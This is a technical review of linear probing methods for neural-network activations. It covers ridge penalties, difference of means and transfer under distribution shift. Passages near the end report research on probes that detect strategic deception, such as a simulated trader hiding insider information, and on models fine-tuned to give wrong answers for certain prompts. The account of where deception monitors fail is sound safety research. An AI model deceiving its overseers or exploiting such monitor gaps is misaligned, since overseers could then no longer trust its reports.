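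Probing datasets are often below or near this threshold. In *RAPTOR*, a study of ridge-penalised probes, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted a nearly unpenalised support vector machine at 28 layers for each of six datasets. In 152 of the 168 fits, it classified every training example correctly. Some fits stopped before converging, so the researchers treat the count as a diagnostic, not proof.

When the training data are separable, unpenalised logistic weights grow without limit, and their direction depends on the optimiser's path. Soudry and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent tends to the maximum-margin direction, the one a hard-margin support vector machine finds. Once every example is on the correct side, an example with label y and score s contributes a loss of roughly e^(−ys). As the weights grow, the examples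 with the smallest margins dominate the total loss, and each further step adds mostly their activations to the weights. The direction approaches its limit very slowly, so stopping training at different times can give different directions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that optimisers with adaptive step sizes, such as Adam, reach noticeably different solutions on the same separable data.

The maximum-margin direction fits the noise of individual examples, which is easy when there are many dimensions. In the isotropic example with d = 4,096, each noise vector has a squared length of about 4,096, while the dot product of two different noise vectors has a magnitude of about 64 and a random sign. Adding 1/4,096 of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore raises that example's score by about 1 and changes every other score by about 1/64. This lets a probe correct difficult training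 examples one at a time with little effect on the rest, but the corrections add random error to its scores on new examples.

With 1,000 examples, the standard high-dimensional formulas for this case give the maximum-margin direction a cosine of about 0.63 with v and an accuracy of about 90%. On the same data, the difference of means has a cosine of 0.70 and an accuracy of 92.0%. The gap is modest because the maximum-margin solution also averages over most of the examples when d is much larger than n.

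### Logistic regression before the data become separable

Logistic weights are unreliable well before the classes become linearly separable. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent Gaussian inputs, or five examples per coefficient, which practitioners often regard as reasonably safe. The fitted coefficients scattered around 1.499 times their true values. In another simulation with the same signal strength, repeated on 10,000 fresh datasets, the fitted coefficients of inputs whose true coefficient was zero had a standard deviation of 4.75, whereas the textbook formula gives 2.66.

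The scatter changes the direction of the fitted coefficients, while stretching them all by the same factor does not. The two numbers can be combined because both simulations had the same overall signal, which is the only property of the true coefficients that the theory depends on. Together they imply a cosine of about 0.84 between the fitted and the true coefficients, or 32 degrees.

A shortage of examples makes logistic weights too large and the probe overconfident, whereas attenuation from noise in the activations makes the weights too small. Significance tests also fail when examples are scarce. In Sur and Candès's simulation, a standard test at the 5% level flagged 10.8% of the inputs that had no effect, so it is risky to use such tests to decide which activation entries matter.

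### How strong the ridge penalty should be

A stronger ridge penalty moves the weights from the least-squares solution towards the difference of means. With a finite sample, it also reduces random error, because it shrinks the weights along directions with small sample variance, where inverting the sample covariance matrix amplifies errors most.

If the noise is isotropic and the groups are equally large, the covariance matrix doesn't help, so the strongest penalty should be best. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues analysed two such Gaussian clouds, with n and d growing in a fixed ratio, in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (2020). They found that regularisation can sometimes reach the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest any method could achieve from the same data. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) confirms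 that for balanced groups the error approaches this optimum as the penalty goes to infinity.

When the groups differ in size, a large enough penalty makes the probe assign every example to the larger group, because the weights shrink towards zero but the bias b does not. The probe's direction is still the difference of means, and resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

The preference for very strong penalties doesn't carry over to structured data. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* finds that the best penalty is finite on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The paired example suggests the same, since a probe that ignores the correlations is less accurate than it could be once the sample is large enough to estimate them.

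When the label follows a linear rule exactly, *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* finds that logistic regression with the best ridge penalty comes extremely close to the Bayes-optimal error. Least squares does worse, and its error rate falls only as 1/√(n/d) as n/d grows, compared with 1/(n/d) for the maximum-margin solution.

All these results concern accuracy, and the penalty that is best for accuracy may be a poor choice for finding v. In the paired example with 10,000 examples, a probe trained with no penalty is more accurate than one trained with a very strong penalty (99.4% against 96.8%), but its direction is further from v (50 degrees against 18).

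### Tuned ridge probes on language models

Gao and colleagues tested whether tuning the penalty helps enough to justify the effort. They used six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets of human-written text on subjects such as film reviews, facts about cities, hate speech and sarcasm. For each layer, they took the activation at the last token and divided every entry by its standard deviation. They then fitted logistic probes with 100 different ridge penalty strengths, chose the strength that gave the highest accuracy on validation data, and refitted the probe on the training and validation data together. Finally, they divided the probe's weights by the same standard deviations to get a direction in the original activation space.

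To measure stability, they repeated the procedure 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the examples, and averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of fitted directions. The accuracies below are averages over all 36 combinations of model and dataset, and the stability values are medians over 18 of them.

| Method | Accuracy, average over layers | Accuracy, best layer | Stability |
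|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, tuned ridge | 81.9% | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Logistic, fixed ridge | 78.3% | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 74.7% | 82.7% | 0.99 |

Tuning made the logistic probe more accurate and more stable. The difference of means was the most stable and the least accurate, as the theory predicts for a method that doesn't estimate a covariance matrix or cancel noise. Its lower accuracy may be partly due to the threshold, which the researchers set halfway between the class means and did not adjust.

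The tuned probe still estimates a readout direction. A very strong penalty brings it close to Bickel and Levina's independence rule, which divides each entry of the difference of means by its variance, rather than to the difference of means itself. This happens because standardisation divides the activations by their standard deviations, and the weights are then divided by them again.

The researchers also argue that accuracy depends much more on the ratio n/d than on n itself. They varied n for 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and found a median rank correlation of 0.86 between the accuracies and a predictor based on their high-dimensional theory. This is weaker evidence for the ratio than it appears, because d stayed fixed within each combination, so n/d and n rose and fell together. They also report each correlation at whichever ridge strength made it highest.

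### Penalising the scores instead of the weights

Penalising extreme scores also stops logistic weights from growing without limit. Label smoothing does this by replacing the targets 1 and 0 with less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05. Beck and colleagues study a family of such methods, which they call logit regularisation. The loss on each example is (1 − α) times the logistic loss plus α times a function that grows with the size of the score, such as its square.

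This change gives each example's loss a minimum at a finite value of ys. Training then gathers the scores as tightly as possible around the target value instead of pushing them towards infinity. The cluster is tightest relative to its mean when the score has the least noise, so the best direction for Gaussian data is Fisher's S⁻¹v. If the loss is quadratic, the same formula with the sample mean and covariance gives the best direction for any data with more examples than entries. Logit regularisation makes a logistic probe behave much like least squares.

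The gain is largest in an idealised case with no noise along v. The probe can then give every training example exactly its target score by pointing along v. If n is greater than d, no other weight vector does this, so the probe classifies new examples perfectly. Unregularised logistic regression needs n to exceed 2d for the same result, because with fewer examples other weight vectors can also separate the training data. For activations with 4,096 entries, the requirement drops from about 8,200 examples to about 4,100.

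Real activations do vary along v, and in that case the theorem is less reassuring because it guarantees alignment with a direction computed from the sample covariance. Where the loss is close to quadratic, the earlier least-squares table applies, including the 67-degree error at 5,000 examples. Beck and colleagues find that regularisation helps only above a certain level of noise perpendicular to v.

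They also prove something awkward for anyone who reads directions from accuracy. If n exceeds d, multiplying all the perpendicular noise by a constant does not change the regularised probe's accuracy, because the perpendicular weights shrink or grow to compensate. The direction does change. Its cosine with v is

1 / √(1 + (C/σ)²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the perpendicular noise and C is a constant that does not depend on σ (it is not the covariance matrix here). If C = 0.5, the cosine is 0.89 at σ = 1 and 0.20 at σ = 0.1. Quieter perpendicular directions lead to worse alignment at exactly the same accuracy.

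In a test on photographs of planes and cats, the researchers fitted linear classifiers to the last hidden layer of an image network. Adding regularisation raised accuracy sharply, but its strength made little difference. When they enlarged the part of the activations perpendicular to the class means, the unregularised classifier got much worse, while the regularised one was more robust. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show which classifier was closer to the concept's direction.

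### Refitting on resampled data

Random error is the part of the problem that a researcher can measure without knowing v, by comparing directions fitted to independent samples. These directions share the signal but have unrelated errors, which are almost perpendicular in many dimensions. Gao and colleagues note that the cosine between two of these directions is therefore approximately the square of each one's cosine with the direction they share.

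For the difference of means this gives a simple check. Split the data into two halves, estimate the direction in each, and let r be the cosine between them. The full sample has half the squared error of either half, so

squared cosine of the full-sample estimate ≈ 2r / (1 + r)

In the isotropic case with 1,000 examples, r is about 0.33 and the formula gives 0.49. The square root of 0.49 is 0.70, which is the correct cosine with v.

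Refits that share examples look more stable than they are. If two refits each drop a random 20% of the data, about 80% of the examples in one also appear in the other, so most of their random error is the same. In the isotropic example their cosine would be 0.89, although each direction is almost 50 degrees from v. Gao and colleagues measured a stability of 0.99 for the difference of means. Corrected for this overlap, that corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.98 with the direction that unlimited data would give, so sampling error was a minor problem for that method in a typical case.

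That limiting direction may differ from the encoding direction. A strong penalty can also make refits give similar directions by pulling them all towards the same wrong one.

Resampling also can't detect a feature that correlates with the label, because the correlation is present in every resample. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how much such features can contribute. For each of 148 visual concepts, they fitted an ordinary probe, collected images that it wrongly classified as containing the concept, and used those images as the positive examples for a second probe. Although its training images did not contain the concept, the second probe detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The mean cosine similarity between the two probes was 0.62. This probably overstates their overlap, since the researchers selected images that scored highly along the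 first probe's direction, so the 74% accuracy is stronger evidence.

Finally, resampling individual examples assumes that they are independent, but many datasets contain several statements about the same person or city. A random split can put related statements on both sides. When Gao and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with all statements about a subject on the same side, the tuned probe's advantage over a more complex nonlinear method fell from 1.94 percentage points to 0.01 on a dataset of factual claims. A stability check on such data should drop whole subjects at a time.

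## What happens when the noise changes after fitting

A linear probe gains accuracy by using some parts of an activation to cancel noise in others. This works only while the noise keeps roughly the correlations it had during fitting. If those correlations change, the same weights can add noise. The encoding direction v doesn't depend on cancellation, so it is the safest choice when nothing is known about the new noise. In tests on language models, however, the difference of means sometimes transfers better than logistic probes and sometimes worse, partly because v can differ between datasets.

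### When correlations weaken or reverse

In the two-coordinate example, where v = (1, 0) and the noise has unit variances and correlation 0.8, the best weights are (1, −0.8). On new data with noise correlation c, these weights still give expected outputs of +1 and −1, but the output variance is 1.64 − 1.6c. The table compares the fitted weights with v and with a direction between them, again assuming Gaussian noise and equally common labels.

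| Correlation in the new data | Accuracy of (1, −0.8) | Accuracy of (1, −0.4) | Accuracy of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.2% | 91.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 78.3% | 82.3% | 84.1% |
| −0.8 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 84.1% |

At zero correlation, the second entry contains no information about the noise in the first, so subtracting it only adds noise. At −0.8, the second entry tends to be low when the first is high, so subtracting it makes the error larger. The fitted weights are more accurate than v only if the correlation stays above 0.4, half its original value.

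A change in the noise's variance can also reduce the probe's accuracy. If the correlation stays at 0.8 but the standard deviation of the second entry's noise doubles, the probe overcorrects and is no more accurate than v. If the standard deviation triples, the probe's accuracy falls to 72.1%.

A shift in the noise's average is easier to repair. If the second entry rises by 1 on every example, all scores fall by 0.8 and accuracy drops to 81.5%. The ranking of the examples doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same, and lowering the threshold by 0.8 restores the lost accuracy.

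Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a standard formula that covers all these cases. In the notation used here, a fixed probe's AUROC on new data is

AUROC = Φ(√2 (w·v) / √(w·Sw))

where v and S describe the new data. The formula assumes that the scores are Gaussian within each group. The researchers tested it with logistic probes on three language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and the measured values mostly lay close to the prediction.

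They also compared each probe with one fitted directly to the new data. The ordinary cosine similarity between the two weight vectors did not reliably predict transfer, and on a group of general language tasks it explained only 6% of the variation in AUROC. The correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data explained at least 93% in every setting. Two weight vectors with low cosine similarity can still give similar scores if they differ mainly in directions where the new activations hardly vary.

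### The safest direction when the noise is unknown

If we know only that the new noise has variance at most q in every direction, then the worst-case output variance w·Sw is q|w|², where |w| is the length of w. The output variance reaches this value when S = qI.

The safest weights minimise q|w|² while keeping w·v fixed. As with isotropic noise, the shortest such vector lies along v, so

w ∝ v

With Gaussian noise, this choice also maximises the worst-case accuracy. In the two-coordinate example, the largest noise variance in any direction during fitting is 1.8. If the variance in every direction stays at or below 1.8 after fitting, the worst-case accuracy is 77.2% for v and 72.0% for (1, −0.8).

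The result assumes the same limit for every direction, so it depends on how the activation entries are scaled. If the limits differ across directions and a covariance matrix T describes them, the same argument gives T⁻¹v.

People usually know more than an upper limit, because the noise in the fitting data says something about future noise. Suppose that the variance in any direction can exceed its value during fitting by at most q. The worst-case output variance is then w·Sw + q|w|², where S is the noise covariance during fitting, and the safest weights are

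w ∝ (S + qI)⁻¹v

With q = 1, this gives the direction (1, −0.4) in the table. It is less accurate than the fitted weights if the noise stays the same, but it loses less accuracy if the correlation disappears or reverses.

A ridge penalty during fitting produces the same family of directions, so it can protect against changes in the noise as well as random error. Choosing the penalty by the probe's accuracy on held-out data from the same source doesn't account for the protection against changes in the noise, because that data has the same noise.

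### When the encoding direction changes too

The worst-case argument assumes that v stays the same, but the direction that separates true from false statements can differ between datasets. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for statements such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and matching statements with "smaller". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets, so a probe along the difference of means for one would label true statements in the other as false and false ones as true. In LLaMA-2-70B, they separated along a common direction.

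Their explanation is that the model also represents features that correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. For example, the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text had a correlation of 0.95 with truth for statements about the meaning of Spanish words, but −0.89 for the same kind of statement with "not" added. The difference of means includes such features, so it is vulnerable if the correlation changes sign.

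*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found signs of a similar change in text that language models generate. It used partial least squares, which behaves like a heavily penalised linear probe, to look for directions that predict whether an answer is correct. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separable when the fitting and test data came from the same source, but hardly at all when the fitting data came from a different task. Probes fitted to each dataset separately worked well, so the information was still present. A change in either v or the noise could explain this, since both affect the best readout direction. But heavily penalised probes rely little on cancelling noise, which suggests that v had moved.

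### Transfer between sets of true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to one group of statements and tested them on others with different topics and sentence structures. The fitting data included statements about city locations and number comparisons, with or without their opposites, and the test data included Spanish translations and claims about companies. They compared logistic regression, the difference of means and an unsupervised method. On new datasets they used the difference of means without the S⁻¹ correction, so that probe didn't rely on the noise covariance staying the same.

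The difference of means did worse than the other methods on the 7-billion-parameter model and about as well as they did on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. On the two larger models, every type of probe fitted to both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later checked whether shared wording could explain some of these transfers. For the two larger models, difference-of-means probes fitted to city statements and their negations had reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on negated Spanish translations. A classifier given only the wording scored 0.50, which is chance.

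*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) repeated the negation test with newer models. No probe generalised from plain to negated statements on any of six topics for Llama-2-7B, but all the simple probes did so on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The differences between probe types became negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards.

These results show that simple probes can transfer well, but they don't show an advantage for the difference of means. One reason may be that Marks and Tegmark built their main datasets from fixed templates so that little except truth would vary. A probe fitted to such data has little noise to cancel, so it loses little accuracy when the noise changes.

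### Models trained to make systematic errors

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested a larger change. They fine-tuned eight language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a particular kind of error when it mentioned "Bob". For addition problems, the error was to treat a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 fine-tuned models.

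In the hardest test, they fitted probes only to Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard questions. They wanted to recover the correct answer even though the model had learned to give a wrong one. The table shows average AUROCs from the February 2024 version of the paper, grouped here into arithmetic and other tasks.

| Probe | Five arithmetic datasets | Six other datasets | All eleven |
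|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Fisher's discriminant (S⁻¹ times the difference of means) | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The difference of means had the best average only because its leads on some datasets outweighed its deficits elsewhere. Logistic regression was ahead on four of the six other datasets, scoring 0.91 against 0.83 on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

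Fisher's discriminant relies most directly on the noise covariance, so a change in the correlations from Alice's prompts to Bob's would explain its low average. Sampling error could also explain it, since the researchers had at most 4,000 examples to estimate the covariance matrix.

### Newer tests with mixed results

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) kept the facts fixed and changed the writing style. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles. They then fitted probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 400 of the questions in textbook style. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the models.

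| Style of the test questions | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook, as in fitting | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Patient | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Clinical note | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Logistic regression and the difference of means had almost equal overall averages. In all four models, logistic regression was better on patient-style questions and the difference of means was better on clinical notes, which differ most from the textbook style because they are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments.

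Mishra and colleagues suggest that the logistic probe's ridge penalty ties the probe too closely to the textbook style. This explanation is unlikely, because a stronger penalty brings the weights closer to the difference of means. A better one is that the probe learned to cancel noise that has a different structure in clinical notes. Random error may also contribute, since the researchers fitted thousands of weights to only 800 examples.

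Logistic regression did better when Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They fitted the probes to activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct while it processed true facts, after an instruction to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic responses, such as those of a simulated trader hiding its use of insider information. All the probe types were about equally good at separating deceptive from honest responses, but logistic regression was the best at separating deceptive responses from ordinary chat, even though the fitting data contained none.

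This fits the theory if the noise the probe learned to cancel, such as variation in topic, is also present in ordinary chat. The logistic probe also had a strong ridge penalty, so its direction probably already lay between the readout direction and the difference of means.

Another way to study transfer is to compare directions fitted to different topics. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its topics into two halves and fitted a direction to each. For English text in one model, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the difference of means and 0.33 with probe weights. In another model the values were 0.46 and 0.37. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the researchers chose the layers where its directions agreed best.

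Some of the disagreement between probe weights is random error rather than an effect of topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* fitted each probe five times, on overlapping parts of the same data. The least similar pair of versions had a median cosine of 0.82 for one model and 0.84 for the other, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. Ying and colleagues' results also show that a low cosine between two probes doesn't mean that either transfers badly.

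### Features that stay constant during fitting

A probe can't learn to cancel a feature that never varies in the fitting data. Suppose v has length 1, another feature moves activations along a unit vector f with v·f = 0.5, and the background noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. If the other feature is constant during fitting, the bias b absorbs its effect. The probe then points along v and classifies 97.7% of examples correctly.

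Suppose the feature takes the values +2 and −2 equally often in later data, regardless of the label. The feature then adds +1 or −1 to each score, and accuracy falls to 75.0%. A probe fitted to data in which the feature varied would have learned to cancel most of its effect and would be 96.0% accurate. In this example, the difference of means does as badly as the original probe because both point along v.

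Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues may have seen a failure of this kind. They fitted a second probe to role-playing scenarios, all of which gave the model a reason to lie. It was much worse than their main probe at separating deceptive responses from ordinary chat. They suggest that the main probe partly detects whether a situation rewards deception. A probe fitted to the role-playing data could not learn to use that feature, because it was the same in every example.

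A constant feature can also change the direction the probe learns for the concept if the network represents combinations of features. One such combination is the exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is present. A linear probe can't compute an XOR from two separate feature directions, so the network has to represent it along a direction of its own.

Language models sometimes have a direction for the XOR of two features even when that combination has no obvious use. In one experiment, LLaMA-2-13B read statements about cities that began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", some of which contained "not". A linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. After the experimenter shuffled the network's weights, the probe did no better than a linear combination of the two separate features could. The XOR direction therefore seems to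 come from training, not just from having many dimensions.

To see the effect on a probe, let a be the concept and g another feature, each equal to +1 or −1. Their product ag is −1 when exactly one of them is present, so it contains the same information as the XOR. Suppose the activation is

x = av + gf + (ag)u + e

where u is the direction for the product. If g = +1 throughout the fitting data, then ag = a, and the concept appears to move activations along v + u. Both the difference of means and a fitted probe will include u, even though g itself has no correlation with the label. If g = −1 in later data, the concept moves activations along v − u instead.

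Suppose v, f and u are perpendicular and the noise is isotropic. For a probe along v + u, each group's expected output differs from the midpoint between the groups by |v|² + |u|² during fitting, but only by |v|² − |u|² afterwards. If v and u are equally long, the later difference is zero and the probe performs at chance. If v is twice as long as u, the separation shrinks by 40%, and a probe that was 97.7% accurate during fitting falls to 88.5%, provided its threshold is still halfway between the groups.

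Probes often transfer much better than chance, so XOR directions probably tend to be weaker than those of the basic features. The LLaMA-2-13B experiment supports this. The presence of "not" and of "Alice" showed up in the first and third principal components of the activations (the directions with the most and third-most variance), while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe fitted to "Alice:" statements also worked on "Bob:" statements, but one fitted to plain statements did much worse on negated ones.

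Researchers disagree about why models represent XORs. Some XORs may be side effects of other computations, while others may help the model, for example by tracking how "not" reverses the meaning of what follows. Either explanation could account for weaker XOR directions, because a model is likely to represent most strongly the features it uses most.

Varying g equally in both classes removes u from the difference of means, because ag then averages to zero in each class. The product becomes ordinary noise, which a probe can learn to cancel. This may be one reason Marks and Tegmark got better transfer after adding negated city statements to the fitting data. Most of the improvement was on negated Spanish translations, where "not" had previously been new to the probe. But with XORs, even a feature unrelated to the concept can matter, which makes it harder to know which features to vary.

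## How far probe weights lie from concept directions in trained networks

In trained networks, probe weights tend to classify better than the difference of means but point further from estimates of the encoding direction v. In the two language models with the most direct measurements, the angle between the probe weights and these estimates typically exceeds 70 degrees. It is unclear how much of that angle comes from noise cancellation, because random error and ridge penalties also change the weights' direction. Some estimates of v are also biased towards the difference of means from the outset.

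### Concepts inserted into images

Nobody knows v for a natural concept, so Pahde and colleagues created concepts that they could switch on and off, in three sets of images:

- In photographs of skin lesions, they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- In X-rays of children's hands, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group.
- In computer-drawn birds, they defined each of ten classes by a single part, such as a beak or a wing, and chose the other parts at random.

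The timestamp and the brightness were useful shortcuts for a network trained on these images, and the defining part was the only valid cue for a bird's class. Representing each of these three concepts could therefore help the networks predict the class.

For each image, the researchers computed the difference between the activations with and without the concept. For the birds, they replaced the defining part with a random one. They scored a direction by its average cosine similarity with these differences.

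The study includes several types of network, including ResNets and vision transformers, but its layer-by-layer comparison uses VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers. The weights of a support vector machine separated the examples better than the difference of means but aligned less well with the concept direction. The gap in alignment was significant in all 13 layers and on all three datasets.

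The two vectors also differed in their largest entries. The researchers checked which image regions mattered most to the neurons with those entries. For the difference of means, these neurons responded to the timestamp, but many of the support vector machine's top neurons responded to unrelated features. Suppressor variables would produce this result.

On the last convolutional layer, for the skin and X-ray images, the researchers centred the activations, divided them by their maximum, or did both. Scaling brought the support vector machine's weights closer to the paired differences, but the difference of means was still closer in every case. The support vector machine is sensitive to scale because it penalises squared weights. An entry with large numerical values needs only a small weight, so the penalty has little effect on it.

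### How the reference direction affects the result

The difference of means was almost certain to do best in this comparison. If m is the average of the paired differences after each is scaled to length 1, then a probe direction w of length 1 has an average cosine similarity of w·m, which is highest when w points along m. When the fitting data consist of the same pairs, the difference of means is also an average of the paired differences, except that longer differences count for more. When the fitting data are other images, it still estimates nearly the same vector if nothing else correlates with the label.

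The paired difference can still serve as the reference direction because it measures how the activation changes when someone changes the concept in the input, which is close to the definition of v. The support vector machine's weights do not point in that direction, and this is the more informative result.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because no direction can score higher than the length of m, which is below 1 when the paired differences point in different directions. Suppose each paired difference is a shared shift of length 1 plus a perpendicular component of length 1 that varies randomly between images. The shared direction then has the highest possible score, 0.71, and a probe that scores 0.35 is about 60 degrees from it. Reading 0.35 as the cosine of that angle would give about 70 degrees.

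### Paired differences in a language model

Adding the same timestamp to every photograph probably produces fairly consistent paired differences. The differences can be much less consistent in language models, as Braun (2025) found with Llama 2-7B-Chat in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The study used 36 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each pair contained the same question twice, once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't. The steering vector was the average paired difference, which here equals the difference of means.

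The individual differences aligned well with the steering vector in the datasets where steering worked best. In the datasets where it worked worst, the differences were widely scattered, and some were perpendicular to the vector. A single vector v describes a behaviour poorly when the differences are this scattered, however accurately one estimates their average.

The average vector was stable within a dataset. For most datasets, the average over 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the average over 500 pairs. This slightly overstates the stability because the 150 pairs came from the same 500. When that cosine is 0.95, the 150-pair average would have a cosine of about 0.93 with the average over unlimited pairs.

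Changing the format of the prompts had a much larger effect. Braun tried seven formats, which differed in whether the prompt contained the answer, an instruction or worked examples. Across these formats, steering vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. One likely reason is that the model is computing the next token after the answer when the prompt contains it, and the answer itself when it doesn't. A difference of means can therefore be estimated precisely and still depend on how a researcher wrote the pairs.

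Braun also compared how well the two groups of activations separate along three directions: the difference of means, the weights of a logistic probe, and Fisher's discriminant. On datasets that were hard to steer, the groups overlapped considerably along the difference of means, but little or not at all along the other two.

Braun measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations used for fitting, so it isn't strong evidence of noise cancellation. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can separate that few points even when their labels are random. Testing whether the fitted directions cancel real noise requires new activations.

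Across datasets, separation along the difference of means correlated significantly with separation along the logistic weights, but not with separation along Fisher's discriminant. Sample size may also explain this, because the data don't fully determine Fisher's direction when there are fewer examples than entries in the activation vector.

### Cosines from 150 language-model probes

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* directly measures the angle between probe weights and patterns. The concept it probes for is whether an activation from the middle of a model's reasoning contains what the model needs to answer correctly. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step and saved the activation at every generated token. They then copied each activation into a second run, in which the same model had to answer the question immediately,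 and labeled the activation positive if that answer was correct.

They fitted 150 logistic probes with a ridge penalty, one for each of 25 tasks at each of three layers in both models. They fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. At the main layer, the average AUROC on held-out questions was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The table collects the probes' cosine similarities, some of which appeared in earlier sections.

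| Median cosine similarity | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Least similar versions of the weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar versions of the pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Least similar versions of the difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agreement of 0.99 between the pattern and the difference of means follows largely from algebra. As derived earlier, it would be exactly 1 for an unpenalised least-squares probe. A logistic probe comes close if most of its predicted probabilities are moderate, because the logistic curve is nearly straight in that range. Most of them probably were moderate here, since the AUROC was around 0.8. The agreement therefore shows that the probes behaved much like least-squares probes, but it provides almost no evidence that either vector points along v.

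Both vectors also include any feature that correlates with the label, such as token position, since activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often. The researchers checked the effect of position on accuracy by shuffling the labels among activations at the same position, so that a probe could learn only each position's success rate. These control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.55 on Llama, so position explains little of the real probes' accuracy. Position could still contribute a lot to the difference of means if it moves activations far.

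The cosine of 0.30 between weights and pattern should be compared with the cosine between random weights and their own pattern. The near-zero cosine of two random directions is too low a baseline, because the pattern is the covariance matrix times the weights, so their cosine can't be negative. Random weights would have a cosine of 1 with their pattern if activations varied equally in every direction, and typically 0.30 if all the variation were spread evenly over 369 of the 4,096 dimensions. The measured values therefore show that the weights and the pattern differ greatly, but not that the weights partly match the concept's direction.

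### Random error and scaling in the same measurements

Some of the angle between the weights and the pattern comes from random error. After balancing the classes, a typical Llama probe had 4,096 weights and about 9,000 training activations. Those activations came from only about 200 questions, and activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so the effective sample was smaller than 9,000.

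Comparing the versions allows a rough correction. Any two versions of a probe share three quarters of their training questions. If they also share three quarters of their random error, a cosine of 0.82 between them implies that each has a cosine of about 0.53 with the direction that unlimited data would give. The corresponding cosine for Qwen is about 0.60.

The pattern has little random error, so dividing the measured cosines by these figures estimates the cosines with unlimited data. The estimates are 0.30/0.53 = 0.57 for Llama and 0.23/0.60 = 0.38 for Qwen, or angles of about 55 and 67 degrees. This probably overcorrects, because the researchers recorded the least similar pair of versions, not a typical one. Random error therefore contributes substantially to the measured angle but probably doesn't account for all of it.

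The remaining angle may come largely from differences in scale between activation entries. The researchers divided each entry by its standard deviation before fitting, so that a few high-variance entries would not dominate the probe, and later converted the weights back to the original units. In those units, a strong penalty pulls the weights towards the difference of means with each entry divided by its variance, as in the *RAPTOR* study described earlier.

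Dividing each entry of the difference of means by its variance can give a very different direction if even a few entries have unusually large variances. Suppose that 3 of 4,096 entries have standard deviations 100 times as large as the rest, and that the concept moves every entry in proportion to its standard deviation. The resulting vector then has a cosine of only 0.35 with the difference of means. This happens without any correlation between entries, and the angle would be zero in standardised units.

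### Testing alignment without a reference direction

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoid the need for a reference direction by testing how a probe responds to changes in the image. They studied 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, an image classifier, and used three main measures of what they call concept alignment:

- Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test image with a random one.
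- The segmentation score is the share of positive contributions to the probe's score that comes from the part of the image containing the object.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's score changes when they alter an image without changing the object, relative to the total change in the activation. It equals 1 if the score doesn't change at all.

The table shows results for probes fitted with 50 positive and 50 negative images. The last row is for a probe trained on outlines drawn by people to predict which parts of an image contain the object.

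| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
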